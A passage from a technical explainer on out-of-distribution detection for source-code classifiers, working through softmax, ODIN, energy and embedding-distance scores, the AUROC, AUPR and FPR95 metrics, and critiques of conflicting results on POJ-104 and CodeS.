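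A program with smaller logits can have higher confidence, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. For example, a known program with a logit of 12 for its own exercise, 8 for a similar one and 0 for the rest gets a confidence of 0.981. An unseen program with a top logit of 10 and 0 everywhere else gets 0.995, because no other logit is close to the top one. Bui's results on POJ-104 fit this pattern, because energy separated unseen programs from known ones better than chance, while confidence was usually higher on the unseen ones. This interpretation is tentative, since Bui's account is inconsistent about which group should have lower energy.

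### A new task made of familiar parts

Unseen programs are rarely made of unseen parts. Suppose one of the 104 exercises is to sort a list of integers, and most students solve it by comparing every pair of elements and exchanging those in the wrong order:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
  for (j = i + 1; j < n; j++)
    if (a[i] > a[j]) { t = a[i]; a[i] = a[j]; a[j] = t; }
```

An exercise that is not on the list asks how many pairs are in the wrong order:

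```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
  for (j = i + 1; j < n; j++)
    if (a[i] > a[j]) count++;
```

The next table gives invented amounts that each cue adds to the logits.

| Cue | Added to the "sort" logit | Added to each other logit | In the sorting program | In the pair counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads integers into an array | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Inner loop starts just after the outer index | 5 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
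| Compares two elements of one array | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Exchanges two elements | 4 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Prints the array in a loop | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |

The classifier gives the sorting program a logit of 18 for "sort" and 3 for each other label, so its confidence in "sort" is 0.99997. The pair counter lacks two cues, which lowers its "sort" logit to 12, but the confidence is still 0.987.

Reading the input adds 3 to every logit, which softmax cancels, so it doesn't affect either figure. The same is true of any boilerplate that all the known exercises share. Such code makes an unseen program look ordinary, but it can't raise the probability of one label over another. Confidence is high only when the unseen program contains features that distinguish one known exercise from the others, like the nested loop here.

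The variable `count` may be a cue for another exercise on the list, such as counting the even numbers. If it adds 3 to that exercise's logit, the confidence in "sort" falls only to 0.985. It would have to add almost 6 to bring the confidence below 0.95.

The strength of the nested loop as evidence for "sort" depends on the other labels in the set. If the set also included an exercise on finding pairs of equal numbers, its solutions would contain nearly the same loops. The network would then have to use the exchange of elements to tell the two exercises apart, and it would label the pair counter "sort" with much less confidence. An experiment by Dietterich and Guyer is consistent with this reasoning. When they trained their image network on 80 additional classes, the largest logit among the original ten classes became a much better sign of novelty. Ranking by this logit rated a random unseen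 image as more unusual than a random known one 88.6% of the time, up from 75.7%.

A program that computes the median by sorting the numbers and printing the middle one would be even harder to detect as new, because it contains a complete sort. Dietterich and Guyer expect the same failure for a picture of a new object beside a familiar one. The familiar object activates all its usual features and the largest logit stays high, so the new object goes undetected.

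There is good evidence that code classifiers rely on surface cues. Puri and colleagues' classifier, for example, used only token counts. Bui changed programs without altering their behaviour and counted how often five networks then predicted a different method name. Renaming a variable changed 16% to 28% of the predictions, and inserting an unused string declaration changed 21% to 30%. These experiments measured labels rather than confidence, though, and a cue that can change a label doesn't necessarily make the network confident in it.

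The evidence on confidence itself is better for images. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses "familiarity trap" for new classes so similar to known ones that a classifier confuses them with high confidence. For code, Li, Chen and Yang (2021), in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, argue that pieces of Java share their keywords and special tokens and differ only in the names programmers choose. This is an overstatement, because their own example shows two programmers writing the same function in completely different ways. When Li, Chen and Yang trained a method-naming model on the database engine Presto and tested it on the search engine Elasticsearch, accuracy fell from 47% to 20%, yet confidence distinguished the two projects no better than guessing. Shared cues would explain this, but the researchers treat the correct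 names as already among the model's labels, so the shift is covariate and the result is only weak evidence about unseen tasks.

### Separating the causes on code

No experiment found so far, including in work from 2025 and 2026, separates these causes on code. Hu and colleagues concluded that existing OOD detectors do not carry over to code, but did not establish why. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* measures how well detectors work in four situations but does not examine where the confidence comes from. Rathnasuriya and Yang come closest to naming a cause when they write that a model may confidently label a vulnerable function "safe" because it resembles safe code. But they offer this as a motivation for their study, and their experiments use standard test sets in which one of the labels is always correct.

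Such an experiment could start with the task shift in CodeS. To test logit growth, researchers could train the same network for longer or with less weight decay. If confidence on the withheld exercises rose while accuracy on the known ones stayed the same, larger logits would be the likely reason. To test shared cues, they could edit known programs one cue at a time, for example by replacing the swap in a sorting program with a counter, and record how each logit changes.

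Feature collapse and shared cues are the hardest explanations to tell apart, since either would lead the classifier to label the pair counter "sort" with high confidence. Feature collapse removes from the embedding what distinguishes the pair counter from a sorting program, whereas with shared cues alone, the embedding may still contain that information but the last layer gives it too little weight. A classifier trained on embeddings from both known and withheld exercises, like the one Li and colleagues used for images, could show which is the case. If it separated the two groups, a detector that reads the embedding could in principle catch unseen programs that a confidence score misses.

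## How a detector is built and measured

An OOD detector has two parts, a score and a threshold. The OOD score is a single number for each program, and it should be higher for programs that belong to no class in the label set. The detector flags every program whose score is above the threshold, and the classifier labels the rest. A simple OOD score is the negative of the classifier's confidence, so low confidence gives a high score. Other scores use the logits or the embedding. Researchers test each score by mixing programs from known exercises with programs from unseen ones and checking how well the score separates the two groups.

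### Counting AUROC and AUPR

Suppose a test contains three unseen programs and five known ones, with these scores:

| OOD score | Program | Known programs with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Unseen | 5 |
| 0.8 | Known | |
| 0.7 | Unseen | 4 |
| 0.5 | Known | |
| 0.4 | Known | |
| 0.3 | Unseen | 2 |
| 0.2 | Known | |
| 0.1 | Known | |

Pairing each of the 3 unseen programs with each of the 5 known ones gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The unseen program has the higher score in 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 of these pairs, so AUROC is 11/15, or 73%. A tie counts as half a pair. A perfect ranking gives 100% and random scores give about 50%.

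AUROC does not depend on the threshold or the sizes of the two groups, so it is misleading when unseen programs are rare. Suppose the test had 50 known programs instead of five, with ten at each of the known scores in the table. AUROC would still be 73%, but a threshold low enough to catch all three unseen programs would flag 30 known ones instead of three.

AUPR does reflect this change. It is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of flagged programs that are unseen, against recall, the share of unseen programs that the detector flags. One common way to compute it is to lower the threshold to each unseen program's score in turn and average the precision at each step. With five known programs, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 72%. With 50, they are 1/1, 2/12 and 3/33, which average 42%.

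Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established the practice of reporting both measures. They point out that a random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of unseen examples in the test. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used one unseen example for every five known ones, so a random detector would score about 17%. It would score about 54% on Bui's test sets, which contained 10,400 POJ-104 programs and 12,000 unseen ones. An AUPR of 50% would therefore be respectable in the first case but worse than guessing in the second.

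AUPR also depends on whether the known or the unknown examples count as the positive group, the one the detector is supposed to find. In one test, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave some product reviews to a classifier of film reviews. With the same scores, AUPR was 60% for finding the product reviews and 99% for finding the film reviews, while AUROC was 95% either way.

Another weakness of AUROC is that it covers thresholds nobody would use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) compared a neural network that finds vulnerable code with a much simpler linear classifier. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 98.4% and 98.6%. But at thresholds that raised false alarms on 2.9% of the safe code, the network caught 81.8% of the vulnerable code and the linear classifier caught 96.3%.

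### Choosing a threshold without unseen programs

Whoever deploys a detector must choose a threshold in advance, usually without examples of the programs it should catch. The usual method needs only programs from the known classes. For POJ-104, one could compute the OOD scores of the 10,400 validation programs and set the threshold to flag the 520 highest, which keeps the other 95%. Using training programs instead would make the threshold too strict for new programs, because classifiers tend to be more confident on programs they have trained on. If later programs from the known classes differ from the validation programs (covariate shift), the detector may flag far more than 5% of them.

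This method controls false alarms but not misses. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, set a threshold that flagged 5% of known images and applied it to three unseen collections. The detector missed 4.3% of the images in one collection, 11.4% in another and 50.9% in a collection of house numbers. Many benchmarks set a new threshold for each unseen collection, which hides this problem. The paper recommends a single threshold for all of them, chosen on known data or on a separate OOD collection that is not used in the final test.

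Bui chose a threshold for a method-naming model differently, using unseen test programs as well as known ones. The chosen value maximized the difference between the share of unseen programs caught and the share of known ones flagged. This threshold flagged 64% of the methods in the ordinary test set, and Bui concluded that those methods were OOD. The naming score (F1) was much higher on the remaining methods, so the flags picked out difficult methods.

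However, the 64% is hard to reconcile with Bui's main results, in which some threshold for this model catches 95% of unseen programs and flags only 5.34% of known ones, a difference of almost 90 points. The best threshold must achieve at least that difference, so it can't flag more than about 10% of known programs. One of the two results must be wrong unless they come from different data.

### Two meanings of FPR95

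FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Lower is always better, but what it measures depends on which group is treated as positive. Bui treats unseen programs as positive, so the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of known programs that the detector wrongly flags. In *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yan, Duong and colleagues treat known programs as positive, so the threshold keeps 95% of those, and FPR95 is the share of unseen programs that the detector misses.

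The table above has only eight programs, so it can illustrate this at 100% instead of 95%. To catch all three unseen programs, the detector must also flag three of the five known ones, so Bui's version gives 60%. To keep all five known programs, it must miss two of the three unseen ones, so Yan and colleagues' version gives 67%.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose a detector scores 90% of unseen programs above every known one, but the other 10% look so familiar that they score below every known one. To catch 95% of the unseen programs, the detector has to flag all the known ones too, so FPR95 is 100% by Bui's definition. By the other definition, the threshold keeps 95% of the known programs and misses only the familiar-looking 10% of unseen ones, so FPR95 is 10%. The two figures are taken at different points on the same curve, and knowing one isn't enough to calculate the other.

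Both definitions have a long history. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts missed OOD images, while Hendrycks and colleagues count false alarms, in nearly the same words that Bui later used. Papers disagree even within a narrow field such as graph data, where *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) counts misses and *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts false alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers don't state which group is positive, so readers can't tell which error their FPR95 counts.

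### When AUROC falls below 50%

An AUROC below 50% means that known programs usually score higher than unseen ones. The scores are still informative, because negating them reverses the order of every pair and turns an AUROC of 15% into 85%. AUPR and FPR95 can't be converted this simply and have to be recomputed from the negated scores.

Bui reports an AUROC of 14.74% for the confidence of a tree-based network on POJ-104. The network may really be more confident on unseen programs than on known ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar reversal in a model that estimates how likely an image is. The model was trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, but it rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than new photographs of the kind it was trained on.

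The other possibility is a sign error. Bui defines a detector that flags low scores, but elsewhere defines AUROC as the chance that an unseen program gets the higher score. Calculating that AUROC with scores that are lower for unseen programs would invert the result. This mistake would be easy to make with confidence scores, which need a minus sign to serve as OOD scores, whereas energy scores do not. Bui also writes that the two groups are difficult to distinguish by confidence, although an AUROC of 14.74% means that confidence separates them rather well, in the wrong order. The average confidence of each group would show which explanation is right.

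Reversing the score safely fixes a sign error. It is riskier when the model causes the inversion, because the inversion might not occur with another set of unseen programs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests, using minus confidence as the score gave AUROCs between 85% and 99%. Reversing that score because of a result like Bui's would have given AUROCs between 1% and 15%.

### When unseen programs are rare

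Suppose a detector checks 10,000 programs, of which 100 are unseen, and its threshold accepts 95% of known programs and 4.09% of unseen ones. The 4.09% is the FPR95 that Yan and colleagues report for their best detector on Python code with comments. The detector wrongly flags 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 known programs and correctly flags about 96 unseen ones, so only about 16% of its 591 flags are correct.

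The error rates are the same in every row of the next table. Only the number of unseen programs among the 10,000 changes.

| Unseen programs | False alarms | Unseen programs caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 7,673 | 98.7% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 4,796 | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 959 | 68.1% |
| 100 | 495 | 96 | 16.2% |

The top row uses the proportions from Yan and colleagues' test, which had one fifth known examples and one fifth each of four kinds of OOD examples. They chose equal shares because they considered this more convincing than a test with very few OOD examples. Equal shares give a steadier estimate of how many unseen programs a detector misses, but they make its flags look far more reliable than they would be on a website where nearly every submission answers a known exercise.

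In the bottom row, the share of correct flags would rise only to 17% even if the detector caught all 100 unseen programs. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1%. That would require a higher threshold, which would make the detector miss more unseen programs. Arp and colleagues give a similar warning about security software. If harmless events are 100 times as common as attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless events raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

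### How the test set can give the answer away

A detector's score depends much on which unseen examples it is tested on. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on newspaper text to label each word with its part of speech. Minus confidence separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but only 61% for blogs, which are closer to newspapers in style. The differences can be even larger for code. One detector tested by Yan and colleagues scored 99.85% on Python functions paired with the wrong comment and 49.17% on functions with a planted bug.

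A test can also be easy for reasons unrelated to the task a program performs. If every unseen file is longer than every known one, a detector that counts lines has an AUROC of 100%. Indentation and blank lines can also help a model that reads the raw text tell unseen files from known ones. A typical parser discards them, so a network that receives only syntax trees can't use them.

It is harder to hide where a program came from. Arp and colleagues trained two malware classifiers on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, one classifier's detection rate fell from 96% to 85% and the other's from 88% to 73%. Source code contains similar clues. In a collection of vulnerable and safe code, 115 of the 116 text buffers of size 32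 were in safe snippets. Two classifiers that identify a program's author relied heavily on template code that programming contestants paste into every file, and their accuracy fell by 48% when the researchers removed unused code from the test files.

Bui's test could have the same problem, because the known programs come from POJ-104 and all the unseen ones from CodeNet, which draws on other websites. The programming language is another clue. POJ-104 mixes C and C++, but Bui took only C programs from CodeNet, so a program that prints with the C++ command `cout` is almost certainly a known one. In the method-naming test, the known examples are methods from Java projects and the unseen ones are submissions to judge websites, so code that reads its input from the keyboard would strongly suggest an unseen example. Bui's experiments don't show how much the detectors relied on such clues.

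Careful selection can remove some of them. Yan and colleagues used GitHub code as known data and took unseen examples in the same programming language from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, sampling them to match the lengths of the GitHub comments and code. The task shift in CodeS controls for origin more directly, since the known and withheld exercises come from the same collection. Solutions to different exercises still differ in length, so a detector that only counts lines is a useful comparison. If it does as well as the neural network's score, the test may be measuring little more than length.

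When the unseen programs have to come from another website, researchers could also test the detector on programs from that website that solve exercises the classifier has labels for. These programs have a correct label, so a detector of unseen tasks should flag them about as rarely as other known programs. If it flags most of them, it is detecting which website a program came from.

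## Scores read from a trained classifier

A trained classifier can supply an OOD score without any change to its weights. Maximum softmax probability, ODIN and energy use its logits, while Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance use its embeddings. Researchers developed these scores mainly on images. Two early studies that tested several of them on code ranked them in almost opposite order.

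### Scores from the logits

Maximum softmax probability is another name for the confidence. As an OOD score it takes a minus sign:

score = −max pₖ

The score is based on the idea that a network should divide its probability among several labels when none fits. It needs no settings or stored data, but it depends almost entirely on the top class's closest rivals. In an earlier example, a known program with logits of 12 and 8 for two similar exercises therefore got a lower confidence (0.981) than an unseen program with a single logit of 10 (0.995).

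ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", modifies this score in two ways. It first divides every logit by a temperature T:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

detectors, a Python library of OOD scores, sets T to 1,000 by default. All 104 values are then close to 1/104. The largest is 0.00973 for a known program with a top logit of 12 and 0.00969 for the web-address parser, whose top logit is 8. Such small differences are enough, because a detector needs only the order of the programs. When T is large, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, which gives

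max pₖ(T) ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T)

Here K is the number of classes, z_max is the top logit and z̄ is the average of all the logits. At high temperature, ODIN therefore ranks programs by how far the top logit exceeds the average, and a single other logit close to the top one has little effect. The difference is 11.8 for the known program with a similar exercise on the list and 9.9 for the unseen program, so ODIN ranks them correctly.

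The other modification is a small change to the input:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ln max pₖ(T))

ODIN shifts every number in the input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top class's probability, then runs the network on the shifted input. The shift is meant to raise confidence more for known inputs than for unseen ones. The Alan Turing Institute's *Out-of-Distribution Detector for Neural Networks*, a guide to the method, lists the extra computation as an obstacle to real-time use. Source code poses a more basic difficulty because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount. ODIN has to shift the vectors that represent the tokens instead, and the shifted vectors don't correspond to any actual program.

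ODIN also has its own failure case. If a network gives an unseen program a logit of 4 for one exercise and −8 for each of the other 103, the top logit is 11.9 above the mean, as large a lead as for the clearest known program. The lead is large because the other logits are so low, even though a logit of 4 is weak evidence for the top exercise.

Energy avoids this by measuring the overall size of the logits:

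E = −T × ln Σ exp(zₖ/T)

T is usually 1. Higher energy should indicate an unfamiliar program, so energy can serve as an OOD score without changing its sign. The known program with a confidence of 0.9994 has an energy of −12.00, and the parser with a confidence of 0.967 has −8.03. With 104 classes, energy is at most ln 104 (4.64) below the negative of the top logit, and usually much closer to it.

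Liu and colleagues connect the two scores through an identity that holds at T = 1:

ln(confidence) = E + z_max

For the parser, adding the energy (−8.03) and the top logit (8) gives −0.03, and exp(−0.03) is about 0.97, the highest softmax probability. A known input tends to have a lower energy and a higher top logit than an unseen one. Because these differences have opposite signs, adding the two terms cancels much of the information that either would give alone.

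Why energy should be lower for known programs is less clear. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the correct class's logit, which dominates the sum. But a training step raises that logit by exactly as much as it lowers the others together, if one treats the logits as freely adjustable. For a small step of size η, energy falls by about

η × (p_y − Σ pₖ²)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. This is never negative when the correct class already has the largest probability, but it can be when the network is wrong. A deeper problem is that adding 5 to all of a program's logits leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not directly fix the overall level that energy measures.

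The table compares the three scores on invented logits. Higher confidence, a larger lead and lower energy should all indicate a more familiar program.

| Program | Logits | Confidence | Lead over average logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exercise | 12, rest 0 | 0.9994 | 11.9 | −12.00 |
| Known exercise with a similar one on the list | 12, 8, rest 0 | 0.981 | 11.8 | −12.02 |
| Unseen exercise | 10, rest 0 | 0.995 | 9.9 | −10.00 |
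| Web-address parser | 8, rest 0 | 0.967 | 7.9 | −8.03 |
| Web-address parser, 5 more on every logit | 13, rest 5 | 0.967 | 7.9 | −13.03 |

Energy handles the first four programs correctly, but in the last row it ranks the parser as the most familiar program of all.

The benefit was uneven on real images too. Liu and colleagues tested a ten-class network on six collections of unseen images. The energy score raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it did worse than softmax on textures and house numbers. The gain was much larger at the threshold that kept 95% of the known images, where the share of unseen images the detector missed fell from 51% to 33%.

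### Scores from the embedding

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a program's embedding **h** lies from the nearest class average. For each class k, the detector computes the average training embedding **μ**ₖ. It also computes one covariance matrix Σ, which records how embeddings vary around their class averages. The score is

score = minₖ (**h** − **μ**ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**h** − **μ**ₖ)

The inverse matrix gives less weight to differences in directions where programs of the same class vary a lot. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, which varied independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A program 10 units from its class average in the first number would score 1, while a program 4 units away in the second would score 16.

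This score is attractive because it doesn't use the flat boundaries of the last layer. An embedding can lie deep inside the region for "sort", and so get high confidence, yet be far from the embeddings of all the sorting programs in the training data.

The score assumes that each class forms a single cluster around its average, but programs can easily violate this assumption. If half the solutions to a sorting exercise use bubble sort and half use merge sort, their embeddings may form two clusters with the class average in the empty space between them. An unseen program whose embedding falls on that average scores 0, lower than any real solution.

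The covariance is also hard to estimate, because for embeddings of 600 numbers the matrix has 180,300 distinct entries. Inverting the matrix magnifies directions in which the training programs hardly vary, so a small, irrelevant difference can dominate the score.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The detector stores the training embeddings, often after scaling each to length one, and computes

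score = ‖**h** − **h**₍ₘ₎‖

where **h**₍ₘ₎ is the m-th closest stored embedding. An unseen program halfway between the bubble sorts and the merge sorts now gets a high score, because no training program is near it.

The detector can make mistakes if m is too small or too large. With m = 1, a single odd training program makes any program near it look familiar. With m = 50, a correct merge sort could look unfamiliar if the training data contained only ten merge sorts, because its fiftieth neighbour would be some other kind of program. The detector must also store and search all the embeddings, which for POJ-104 means 31,200 vectors of 600 numbers each, or about 19 million numbers.

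Neither distance helps if the encoder has discarded the relevant difference, as with the sine and cosine tables, whose embeddings can be identical.

### POJ-104 against CodeNet

Bui compared four of the five scores, leaving out nearest-neighbour distance, in the test of POJ-104 programs against C programs from CodeNet. The table gives AUROC for four networks with only ordinary training. The reversed softmax column shows what the softmax AUROC would be if the score's sign were reversed.

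| Network | Softmax | Softmax reversed | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based convolutional network | 14.74% | 85.26% | 43.66% | 51.98% | 74.05% |
| Recurrent network | 9.74% | 90.26% | 56.45% | 48.45% | 82.34% |
| TreeCaps | 25.46% | 74.54% | 49.12% | 62.82% | 84.28% |
| Transformer | 20.88% | 79.12% | 45.45% | 60.57% | 73.95% |

Energy had the highest AUROC of the four scores for every network. It also had the highest for four of the five networks that Bui trained to name methods, while softmax again stayed below 50% on all five. Taken at face value, the results mean that softmax performs worse than chance on code and that energy corrects much of the problem.

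However, Bui withdrew the preprint in May 2022 because of "some flaws in our experiments", and promised a corrected version. The notice doesn't identify the flaws, but some of the results for method naming are identical across networks. Four networks have an AUPR of 40.59% for ODIN, and three have an FPR95 of 89.71% for softmax. Separate experiments rarely agree to two decimal places, so someone may have copied figures from one row to another.

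At least one pair of figures is also mathematically impossible if the test contained equal numbers of known and unseen methods, and Bui describes the data as balanced. For the tree-based network, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 34.55% and an AUPR of 85.56%. With that AUROC, AUPR is highest when 34.55% of the unseen methods score above every known method and all the others score below every known method. Even then it is only

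1 − ln(2 / 1.3455) = 60%

An AUPR of 85.56% would require more than five unseen methods for every known one.

*Towards Robust Models of Code via Energy-Based Learning on Auxiliary Datasets* (Bui and Yu, 2022) is the published version, a three-page software engineering conference paper. It covers only the tree-based network, reports FPR95 but not AUROC, and drops Mahalanobis distance and ODIN. It also adds a data preparation step in which the program NiCad removes copied code, yet FPR95 is still 99.71% for softmax and 68.62% for energy, as in the preprint.

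Removing copies and drawing a new random sample of 60,000 CodeNet programs should have changed at least the decimals in the results. The preprint may have included the same step without mentioning it, or the published figures may come from the old experiment. Bui and Yu don't discuss the withdrawal or say what they corrected, and their paper doesn't link to code that others could use to repeat the test.

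### Withheld exercises in CodeS

Hu and colleagues found the opposite result for softmax when they tested detectors on the task shift, using the same convolutional network as in their accuracy tests. Their comparison also included outlier exposure, which trains a separate network on examples of unseen inputs. The random splits in the table are a control. Both groups contain the same kind of programs, so AUROC should be about 50%.

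| Collection | Split | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python75 | Withheld exercises | 91.33% | 61.42% | 70.54% | 61.11% |
| Python75 | Random | 50.16% | 62.83% | 49.07% | 49.64% |
| Java250-S | Withheld exercises | 80.99% | 44.85% | 70.78% | 52.67% |
| Java250-S | Random | 50.06% | 49.69% | 52.25% | 48.12% |
| Python800-S | Withheld exercises | 78.88% | 13.13% | 53.14% | 50.45% |
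| Python800-S | Random | 49.67% | 37.63% | 48.55% | 50.00% |

Softmax was the best score on all three collections. Hu and colleagues conclude too broadly that OOD detectors from other fields do not carry over to code. Softmax also comes from outside software engineering, and 91.33% is within the range that Hendrycks and Gimpel found on images.

The ODIN results look faulty. The random split of Python75 is a control, because its two groups should be indistinguishable, yet ODIN separated them with an AUROC of 62.83%, slightly better than it did on withheld exercises. Each group contains 10,050 programs, and if the detector ran on all of them, chance would rarely move AUROC more than one point from 50%. On Python800-S, the same control gave an AUROC 12 points below 50%. Something other than the exercises must have affected the scores, so ODIN's AUROC of 13.13% on withheld exercises from Python800-S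 is poor evidence that it ranks unseen exercises as more familiar than those in the training set.

Hu and colleagues released their data, trained models and detector scripts, so others can look for the cause. They adapted their ODIN script from the original code for images. Bui describes ODIN only as softmax with a temperature and doesn't mention that ODIN also changes the input, so the two studies may have tested different methods under the same name.

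Softmax also responded to covariate shift, where every program still has a correct label. On Python75, its AUROC was 82.82% for programs with rare tokens and 77.89% for programs with unusual syntax trees. Across the ten covariate-shift tests, AUROC correlated closely with the classifier's loss of accuracy. It was 48.20% for programs by new programmers, on which accuracy was unchanged, and highest for programs with rare tokens, on which accuracy fell by 36 points. A softmax threshold meant to detect unseen exercises would therefore also reject many programs with rare tokens, although the classifier labels 61% of all rare-token programs correctly.

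### Why the two studies disagree about softmax

A different source of unseen programs could explain part of the conflict. Programs from another website usually make detection easier, but they could also raise the classifier's confidence. For each feature detector, the tree-based network keeps the largest value found anywhere in the program, so adding code can raise these values but never lower them. If the CodeNet programs were longer than those in POJ-104, they might have larger embeddings and therefore larger gaps between logits. Bui and Yu don't compare the lengths in their accounts of the data.

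Differences between the networks are a weaker explanation, because softmax fell below 50% for all of Bui's networks, including a recurrent one that, like Hu and colleagues' network, reads tokens in sequence. Still, neither study ran the other's network or used the other's data.

Some CodeNet programs may solve exercises that are also in POJ-104, because both collections come from judge websites, where simple tasks such as finding the largest number are common. Neither version of Bui and Yu's work describes comparing the two sets of exercises. NiCad would not rule out shared exercises, since it looks for similar code and two students can solve the same exercise with very different programs.

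Overlap of this kind would have a limited effect, though. Suppose a fifth of the supposedly unseen programs solve known exercises and score like other known programs. They would come out ahead in half of their pairs, so a detector with an AUROC of 80% on the truly unseen programs would show

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

Overlap could therefore have made energy look worse than it is. But overlap only pulls AUROC towards 50%, so it can't explain the softmax score of 14.74%.

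Confidence and energy usually agree about which programs are familiar, since larger logits tend to come with larger gaps between them. In Bui's results they disagree for every network, which a sign error of the kind described earlier could explain. If both signs are right, unseen programs mostly had smaller logits than known ones but larger gaps. The invented logits above show that this can happen, but it would be surprising in most pairs of programs and for so many networks.

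The sign of the energy score is probably correct. Bui also trained networks to give unseen programs higher energy, and their AUROC was close to 100%, as expected if the calculation treated high energy as a sign of an unseen program. An error is therefore more likely in the softmax score. Reversing its sign would make the softmax results agree with CodeS and beat energy for three of the four networks, which would remove the main support for preferring energy on code. This explanation is also incomplete, because it leaves ODIN close to guessing for the tree-based network, while softmax and energy both work.

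The two studies agree most closely about Mahalanobis distance. On POJ-104 its AUROC stayed within about seven points of guessing, so it was weak whichever sign of the score is correct, and in CodeS it did worse than softmax on every collection. CodeS also gives reasonable evidence that confidence contains some information about unseen exercises. It is unclear whether energy contains more, because Hu and colleagues didn't test it and Bui's comparison is unreliable.

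Both results are early. Hu and colleagues published theirs in a conference track for new and emerging ideas. They gave detector results for only one network and did not report how much those results vary between training runs.

### How the ranking depends on the embeddings

Recent comparisons on images suggest that these scores may have no stable ranking. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision Transformers, grouping the unseen images by how closely they resembled the known ones. For convolutional networks, scores based on the gaps between classes did best on closely related images, while scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the resemblance weakened. For fine-tuned Transformers, the leading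 scores were mostly those that measure how much of an embedding is lost when it is reconstructed from the main directions of the training data.

They connect these changes to neural collapse, in which a well-trained network tends to pull the embeddings of each class towards a single point and align the last layer's weights with those points. Scores that use class averages or boundaries did better when the collapse was stronger. This makes sense for Mahalanobis distance in particular, since a class contracted to a point cannot form two separate clusters. The correlation between the measured geometry and the ranking of the scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, so the geometry accounts for only part of the ranking.

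The number of classes also matters. In a comparison that *RankOOD* (2025) reports, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 84.20% on a set of ten image classes to 58.69% on a set of a hundred, while that of softmax fell only from 88.03% to 80.27%. A relative version of Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole, still reached 80.15% with a hundred classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier similarly cite earlier work in which rescaling the embeddings largely removed the instability of Mahalanobis distance on a large image collection. The weak results on POJ-104, which has 104 classes, may therefore be due more to the unadjusted embeddings than to measuring distance itself.

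Softmax confidence can also work less well when there are many classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the top logit and the confidence often perform similarly with ten classes, but the top logit can be much better on large label sets. Similar classes split the probability, so a known program can get low confidence when a similar exercise is on the list. Energy stays close to minus the top logit, so it may have the same advantage for a classifier with hundreds of exercises. CodeS could be used to test this directly, since its three collections have 65, 200 and 640 exercises in training.

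Other methods change the embedding before computing a score. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large values. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines when such changes can be expected to improve the ranking. Here too, the result depends on the embedding as well as the scoring formula.

Newer work on code doesn't show which score works best on an ordinary classifier. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* concerns models that read comments as well as code. *Deep Learning-Based Out-of-distribution Source Code Data Identification* (2024) proposes LEO, which improves detection by changing what the network learns. LEO learns its own representation from possible vulnerability patterns within and between code samples.

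Someone who deploys a code classifier could still use the work on images to narrow the choice of score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of neural collapse to predict a shortlist of scores for a new network, without showing the predictor any unseen images. They fitted the predictor on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best available score than any single fixed score did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. The measurements require only the training data and the trained network, so researchers could compute them for the models released with CodeS and check whether the predicted scores detect the withheld exercises.

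## Training a classifier on examples of unseen programs

All the scores above come from classifiers trained only on programs that fit one of their labels. The classifiers weren't trained to score other programs differently, so any difference is a by-product. One remedy is to add programs that fit none of the labels to the training data. These auxiliary outliers don't need labels of their own, but it is hard to choose them so that the classifier also learns to reject outliers unlike the ones it was trained on.

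### A 105th class or 104 separate answers

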